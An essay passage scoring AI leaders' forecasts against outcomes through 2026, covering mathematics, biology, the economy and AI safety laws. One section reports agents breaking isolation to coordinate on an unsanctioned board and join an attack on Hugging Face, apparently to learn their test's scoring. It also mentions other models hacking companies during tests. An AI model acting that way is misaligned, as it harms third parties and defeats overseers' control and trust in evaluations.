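| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within twelve | True of Anthropic by January 2026, but not of software in general by either date | Partly fulfilled |
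| Amodei, May 2025 | Within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent | Effects on jobs are small and mixed so far | Not yet due (2030) |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | Fulfilled |
| Altman, October 2025 | It is plausible that OpenAI will have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | OpenAI's agents carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | Fulfilled |
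| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months | People still do most of this work | Not yet due (August 2027) |

Some of these verdicts depend on whose work the prediction covered. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. Ten months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. His prediction was therefore roughly right for Anthropic, though perhaps a few months early, but wrong for other companies.

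Almost every prediction in the table also contains a hedge, and some hedges commit the speaker to much more than others. "Likely" means a chance of more than 50 per cent. Amodei's forecast of powerful AI uses "could", which is compatible with a chance of 5 per cent, so no outcome in 2026 can prove it wrong. Headlines sometimes omit the qualification. Suleyman spoke of most tasks, but Fortune reported in a headline that he had predicted the automation of all white-collar work.

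Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year in 15 months. In October 2024 it was 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters in a forecast about 2040, but it is as long as the one to two years in his January forecast.

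OpenAI more clearly met its goal of creating an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it. Altman called the goal only "plausible" when he announced it, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A system that relies on people for this can count as an intern, but it would not meet the next target, a full AI researcher by March 2028.

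### Mathematics and biology

Altman's forecast of novel insights came true most clearly in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

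*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several other successes from the same year. An OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another result was a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. AI also translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, into a different programming language in under two weeks.

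The best-known result in biology is harder to credit to AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 of its agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude, Anthropic's model. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

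A computer can confirm that a proof is correct wherever the idea came from, but it cannot settle who deserves credit for a discovery, because that depends on what the agents had seen and how much help they had. In early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so it is too soon to count its discovery as a step towards the medical progress that Amodei and Hassabis promise.

### Warnings are harder to score

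The table contains no prediction of catastrophe because the developers seldom put dates on their warnings. Amodei did so once. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its newest model gave this kind of help. No such attack is publicly known, but Amodei's warning was about what AI would make possible, and Anthropic's decision gives it some support.

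Warnings about agents acting without permission have proved more accurate. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that systems from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside companies during tests that summer.

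Safety researchers had expected for years that a capable system would pursue a goal in a way its developer never intended, as happened in this incident. Critics who called such behaviour science fiction were wrong. The incident is much weaker evidence for the warnings about extinction, since the damage was minimal and the agents were apparently seeking information about their test rather than power over anyone.

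### The economy has barely noticed

Building AI has become a huge industry. Spending on datacenters and their equipment in the United States runs at about $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about a percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The gain was about 0.6 per cent when he included the effect of the stock market rise that came with the boom.

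These figures mostly measure the effect of building datacenters and of shareholders feeling richer, though people sometimes quote them as evidence of how useful AI is. A country could get a similar boost from building something useless. Developers promise that people who use AI will produce more, but Furman left this effect out of the calculation. He thinks its first signs are visible, though "debatable and not large".

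Economists disagree about those signs. In Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Erik Brynjolfsson points to a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. He explains it with a "J-curve", in which companies first lose time learning to use a new technology and benefit later. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, looked at much the same upturn for the Federal Reserve and thought it probably came from causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and it is hard to see how such limited use could have doubled a whole country's productivity growth, so this second explanation is more convincing for now.

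Furman expects productivity to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5, but not by the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He said this at a seminar in July, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Over ten years, output per hour would rise by 28 per cent at Furman's rate and by about 160 per cent at 10 per cent a year.

None of this refutes Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, which extends to 2030. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June, and agents have improved since. Economists can also be badly wrong about a young technology. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) quotes Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that it would be clear by 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

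### How have the sceptics done?

Sceptics about AI give dates less often than the developers do, perhaps because they consider "not soon" a complete forecast. These five predictions by sceptics can be checked in the same way as the developers' predictions.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models could answer such questions within about a year | Not fulfilled |
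| Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | A bet that no AI would get an A on most of his exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one of them two months later | Not yet due, but almost certainly wrong |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist, May 2024 | AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years | Measured effects are small so far | Not yet due (2034) |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, around New Year 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | No system met the usual definitions | Fulfilled |
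| Marcus, on the same list | Companies will hype AI agents throughout 2025, but the agents will be far from reliable outside narrow uses | True of most agents, but programming was a large exception | Partly fulfilled |

Acemoglu's forecast is the most useful of these because it is a number. It is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. Feng reports Furman's rough guess that AI may have added about half a percentage point to output per hour since 2019. Output per hour usually rises faster than total factor productivity, so the two figures do not conflict. But if Furman's guess is close to right, Acemoglu's limit looks low for a period with more than seven years left.

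Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that sets out in advance what would prove each of them wrong. They agreed on ten tasks, and judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

The sceptics did worst when they named a particular thing AI would not be able to do, and better when they predicted that AI would be unreliable or that companies would be slow to change. The developers' record is nearly the opposite. Altman was right about new insights and research tasks, while the developers' predictions that failed or came only partly true were mostly about AI replacing a person or getting a drug to patients.

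### Why proofs came before office work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers an explanation: a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where anyone can quickly check the answer, and what it can do on open-ended ones.

The gap has a technical cause. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof in Lean millions of times at little cost. There is no comparable check for choosing a research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and even then experts may disagree. The model therefore gets far less useful practice at choosing topics than at programming or proving theorems.

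METR's latest tests fit this account. METR is known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes about half the time. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The original plot had the horizon doubling every four months, and METR has now added tasks that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

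Kapoor and colleagues got a similar result when they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

Reliability is another part of the explanation. Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the models had to get several variants of a question right every time, they averaged about 86 per cent.

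A small error rate matters more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a clerical job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model finishes the whole job correctly only about 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A mathematician using the same model, however, can throw away a hundred bad attempts and keep one good proof.

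*Beyond the AI Hype*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations, advises people to judge AI's potential by its best results rather than its worst. This is good advice for assessing many of the developers' promises about science, where one success is enough for a discovery, but poor advice for most of their predictions about jobs, which depend on AI working consistently.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, call it transformative, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Their main claim is that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They disagree both with executives who think superintelligence will remove these limits and with people who want technology to fit professions exactly as they are now.

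### Will the gap close?

In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post, Amodei accepted that models had advanced less on subjective tasks than on mathematics and code, but called this "very much a temporary obstacle".

The best evidence on his side comes from METR, whose researchers spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. They saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. However, readers cannot examine the reasons for much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent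 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed, so Cotra estimates that researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

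speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

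The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still judge their own speed just as poorly. The extrapolation also holds only if the acceleration keeps compounding, which one company's record over one year cannot establish.

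Even so, Cotra's argument weakens an inference that a sceptic might draw from the work of Kapoor and colleagues, that AI cannot greatly speed up AI research until it learns to choose good research questions. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already greatly sped up research there, with people choosing the questions and agents doing most of the rest. AI research could therefore accelerate even if AI does not learn to choose good questions.

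On the separate question of whether the gap itself is closing, the evidence so far favours Kapoor and colleagues, but that could change quickly. They plan to repeat their experiments with newer agents. It would clearly support Amodei's view if expert reviewers accepted an agent's paper, or if METR's staff chose to use a test designed by AI.

### From ability to benefit

The developers' leaders have been right about some of AI's abilities, so their predictions about its next abilities deserve somewhat more trust. People who dismissed their promises about science by arguing that AI could only recombine what it had read now need a different argument.

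Correct predictions about AI's abilities are much weaker evidence that the promised benefits will arrive, because the benefits depend on people whom the developers do not control. A drug has to pass its trials, a regulator has to approve it, and somebody has to pay for it. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins and is about as well qualified as anyone to forecast AI's role in medicine, but his company still missed its date for starting trials. Similarly, the past predictions that Albright's judges checked were far more accurate about computing than about anything else.

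The small economic effects so far do not show that the promises are false either. Most firms have hardly begun to use AI, and the medical benefits were never supposed to arrive by 2026. Kapoor and colleagues rightly point out that most people treat the discussion as finished once a sceptic objects that clinical trials, not drug discovery, are the slow part. They would go on to ask whether trials could be made faster without making them less safe. The answer would affect how much patients gain from AI at least as much as the next model will, as the earlier calculation about a century of biology also suggests.

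A record of technical success is even less useful for forecasting who will benefit. If AI eliminated half of entry-level office jobs by 2030, Amodei's prediction would be accurate, but many young people would be worse off unless governments or employers intervened.

The developers could make their promises of benefit easier to check by giving them dates and numbers, as they have done in their predictions about code and research assistants. Amodei's statement that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years comes closest to this. The deadline falls between 2031 and 2036, but the claim is only that AI "could" do this, and it does not specify which diseases count as major or how many patients would have to receive the cure.

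## What could these methods add to the governance of AI?

The AI safety laws that American states have passed regulate what frontier developers publish about the dangers of AI, so they do not require Amodei to explain which diseases he means or why he expects cures within ten years.

### What the current rules examine

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by assisting with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,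 or by evading control.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for finding and reducing these risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the auditors would have checked only whether a developer kept to its own protocols.

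Two of the act's provisions relate closely to a developer's vision. Developers must list each model's intended uses, and they may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act has no such rule about benefits, so a developer that exaggerates how many diseases its model will cure does not break it, though it might break advertising or securities law.

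The definition also leaves out some dangers the developers themselves describe. If AI put a tenth of the workforce out of work over five years, as Amodei thinks it might, this would not count as a catastrophic risk, because it would not be a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline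 for external auditor* (2026).

METR examined a developer's reasoning more directly when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

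None of these five instruments covers whether a developer's purpose is good or its picture of the future is plausible. Two attorneys general came closer with the conditions they set for OpenAI, but they could set them only because OpenAI began as a charity. Safety laws may be right to leave these questions out, since a government that could punish a company for an unpopular forecast would be dangerous. That danger is a reason to give the assessment to people who can publish their findings but can't punish anyone.

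### Assumptions and indicators

A developer that names a date for AGI could also publish its definition of AGI, the probability it assigns to that date and the assumptions behind both. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* shows that this can be done briefly. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and describes its arrival as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. It also reports that the computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency (how much developers get out of the same computing power) about threefold.

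Together, these rates make effective computing power grow 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years. If both rates halved, it would grow 3.75-fold a year (2.5 × 1.5), or only about 200-fold in four years. So a slowdown that sounds moderate would make the four-year total about 250 times smaller. Readers need the rates, not just the date, to work this out and then ask whether there will be enough chips and electricity for the faster growth.

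Developers and their critics could also agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet. Amodei has accepted the principle, and Lawfare quotes him as writing that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that "it could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A legislature could write such criteria into law, for example by lengthening a mandatory wait between models if outside evaluators found that progress had doubled in speed, and shortening it if they found no acceleration for a year. But developers would have a reason to influence whatever the evaluators measured, so the evaluators would need to choose some tests in secret.

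### Keeping watch

RAND Europe's paper recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, to be finished "within months rather than years" and led by someone with great political authority. Such a report could get the attention of heads of government, but it would soon be out of date. The continuous monitoring that NESC recommends would stay current and help governments avoid locking themselves into a technology or a rule.

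SB 53 already includes a little of this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. A parliamentary office could do the same for the developers' forecasts by keeping a dated register of their original wording, stated assumptions and outcomes. The register would cost little. Someone outside the companies should keep it, because published wording can change. OpenAI's 2015 announcement, for example, no longer contains the word "safely".

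### Could citizens write a different vision?

Barkett observes that the developers' essays describe the sick and the poor as people who will benefit, but that the sick and the poor had no part in writing the essays. A public debate of the kind NESC recommends would let more people take part. Neither Barkett nor NESC tested how well such a debate would work, but there have been trials on narrower questions.

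*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries that British researchers held in 2019, each with 18 people, over five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, some more accurate and others better at explaining their decisions, in four situations. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps a rejected person do better next time and helps others notice bias.

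This result is useful because a single rule on explanations for all AI would have gone against the jurors' judgement in half of the cases. But 36 people are a small sample, and nobody had to act on the jurors' decisions.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans voted online on principles for an AI model's behaviour and could propose their own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by about half with its own. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the set it used for its Claude 3 models, so the exercise slightly changed a real product. However, Anthropic decided what to adopt, and most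 participants only voted on statements, without deliberating with each other.

In both trials, people decided how an AI system should behave once it was built. A panel on the developers' visions would need a broader question. Its members could read Altman and Amodei alongside their critics, question both sides, and write their own account of what they want AI to do by 2040 and what they would give up for it. Some might want slower progress and more nurses, and others might want AGI sooner than the companies do. Barkett notes that people in poorer countries often put more weight on precaution and fairness than AI's developers do, so a panel from one rich country could not speak for humanity either.

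### Assessors inside the laboratory

By the time a panel reports, engineers have made many decisions that are hard to undo. Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to deal with this version of Collingridge's problem. They wanted users, critics and social scientists to take part while a technology was still being designed.

Midstream modulation, which the American scholar Erik Fisher began developing in a nanotechnology laboratory in the 2000s, brings this into daily research. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, typically for twelve weeks, and regularly discusses the researchers' decisions with them. They discuss what the decision is, what the researcher is taking into account, what else the researcher could do, and what might follow from each choice.

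Suppose a team at a frontier developer wants its AI agents to complete more long tasks. An assessor might ask what an agent should do when it lacks permission for the next step. The team could then consider rewarding agents for stopping to ask for it, which is much easier to do before training than after an incident.

Daan Schuurbiers tried the method in two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, and reported the results in *What happens in the lab* (2011). The scientists became more aware of the social side of their decisions. Some began to question the values behind their research, which Schuurbiers considered the more important result. The evidence is modest because Schuurbiers both led the discussions and judged their effect, and because scientists who reflect more may still do the same experiments.

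These were not AI companies either. A frontier developer has more secrets and less time than a university laboratory, and an assessor who spends months among friendly colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, so there is a precedent for outsiders working inside the company. However, evaluators mainly check for danger and broken commitments, while an assessor would ask why the team is building something at all. The two jobs should probably go to different people, because researchers may speak less freely to someone who will report their mistakes.

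### Amodei's proposed law as a test case

Amodei's November 2026 plan is a good test for these methods because people may soon vote on something like it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority. Under the plan, the government could block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants this to be compulsory because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

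An assessor would compare the essay with an earlier, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico obtained the bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws.

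Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after other safety advocates also objected. In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He may have listened to the critics, or he may find it easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of which is true than the essay or the leaked draft.

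The assessor could then put these questions to the plan:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Can careful developers really make the risks very small? Would a waiting period slow AI enough? Can export controls keep China behind while American companies slow down? |
| Alternatives | Why limit the speed of progress instead of the level of ability? What would a stricter bill do? Which options did nobody at Anthropic propose? |
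| Beneficiaries | Does a common speed limit protect the company in the lead? Who chooses and pays the evaluators? Who loses if cures come later, or if jobs disappear anyway? |

The assumption that care will be enough matters most. Amodei writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. METR's review supports the complaint. If the risk from Anthropic's models has been low mainly because they could not do much harm, their record so far is little evidence that care will be enough for stronger models.

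Arithmetic can show how much the waiting period would slow runaway self-improvement. If a model may not help to build its successor until w days after it is finished, there can be at most 365/w generations a year, even if training takes no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six generations, which would slow self-improvement substantially. Anthropic's own 14 days would allow 26, which would hardly slow it, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Neither wait limits how much better each generation is. The rule would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements.

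Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that pacing is popular but "no one knows what that means" in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of ability. Such a rule would catch a developer who advances in small steps, but regulators would need a reliable test of ability, whereas a rule based on time only requires counting days. OpenAI's proposed limit, set relative to human ability, would also need such a test.

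An assessor would ask who gains from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. An assessor would also ask whose income that is now. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). But a rule that helps the leader can still make everyone safer, and Anthropic is giving something up by delaying its own work. An assessor would learn more by looking for terms that help the company without adding safety. One candidate is the October draft's provision that developers may pay their own evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Companies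 pay their financial auditors in the same way, and that arrangement did not prevent Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

None of the five principles deals with jobs or sharing the gains. A safety bill need not cover everything, but if Congress passes nothing else, it will have acted on only part of what Amodei predicts. The plan also leaves out patients. If Amodei is right about cures, some people will die because of a delay, and the case for slowing down has to be strong enough to justify those deaths.

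### Speed and access

A technology assessment can be finished in time to inform a law on AI, although the most common objection to these methods is that AI changes too fast for anyone to assess it. Amodei's comparison of political institutions to Treebeard suggests the same worry. But laws are slow as well. TAB finished its ChatGPT study in ten weeks, and an assessor could have completed three such studies in the nearly nine months between SB 53's introduction and the governor's signature.

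Even a fast study can go out of date quickly, as parts of TAB's did, so an office should plan to repeat it. AI may help with this. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA - How can responsible use be achieved?*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) describe how TAB used a language model on its own computers to find emerging topics in large amounts of text. They also see a risk that such tools will narrow the range of perspectives and make assessors dependent on companies with commercial interests. That dependence would be especially problematic if an office used a developer's model to assess that developer.

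A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't see what the companies know. According to RAND Europe's paper, European governments often rely on others for information about frontier AI, which makes technical claims hard to judge. Much of a vision assessment needs no special access, because the visions, contracts and lobbying are often public or become so. But judging whether a vision is plausible can require information that companies don't publish. In METR's review, for example, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

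Legislatures could give a few of their own assessors confidential access to such material. SB 53 provides a starting point, since it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public cannot request these summaries. When developers redact a published document, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An assessor with permission to read the full version could at least tell lawmakers whether the public one was misleading.

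### Politics, power and attention

Assessors have political views, and those who volunteer to study AI companies may be more hostile than most people to those companies. A legislature could publish the analysis before any recommendations and also pay for a second assessment by people with different views. Readers could then see where the two assessors disagree, although this wouldn't make the process neutral. Leaving the visions unexamined also has a political effect, because it favours whoever can publish the most.

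An assessment is also not binding. Congress could ignore OTA's reports, and it eventually closed the office. A legislature can give a report some force by requiring an official response, without giving assessors power over companies. British governments, for example, are expected to reply to a parliamentary committee's report within two months. A minister can reject the advice but has to give reasons in public. Lawmakers could require the same of a regulator, and of any developer that wants a government contract. A developer could still send an answer with no substance, and an assessment cannot replace a law when someone has to stop a dangerous model.

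The last objection is that vision assessment would divert attention and resources from more urgent work. People who work on present harms fear that more study of grand visions will draw attention away from bias, fraud and lost jobs. People who fear catastrophe think it is a waste to analyse essays when dangerous systems may be only a year or two away. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt that public concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other, but budgets and experts are limited. A vision assessment needs only a few social scientists and historians, who would not otherwise be testing models for biological risks. It could also help both groups, since asking who benefits from a vision can reveal present harms, and asking what it assumes can reveal gaps in a safety plan. If a government can pay for only one kind of work, though, it should hire technical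 evaluators, because a study of Anthropic's vision would not detect a model that was hiding what it could do.
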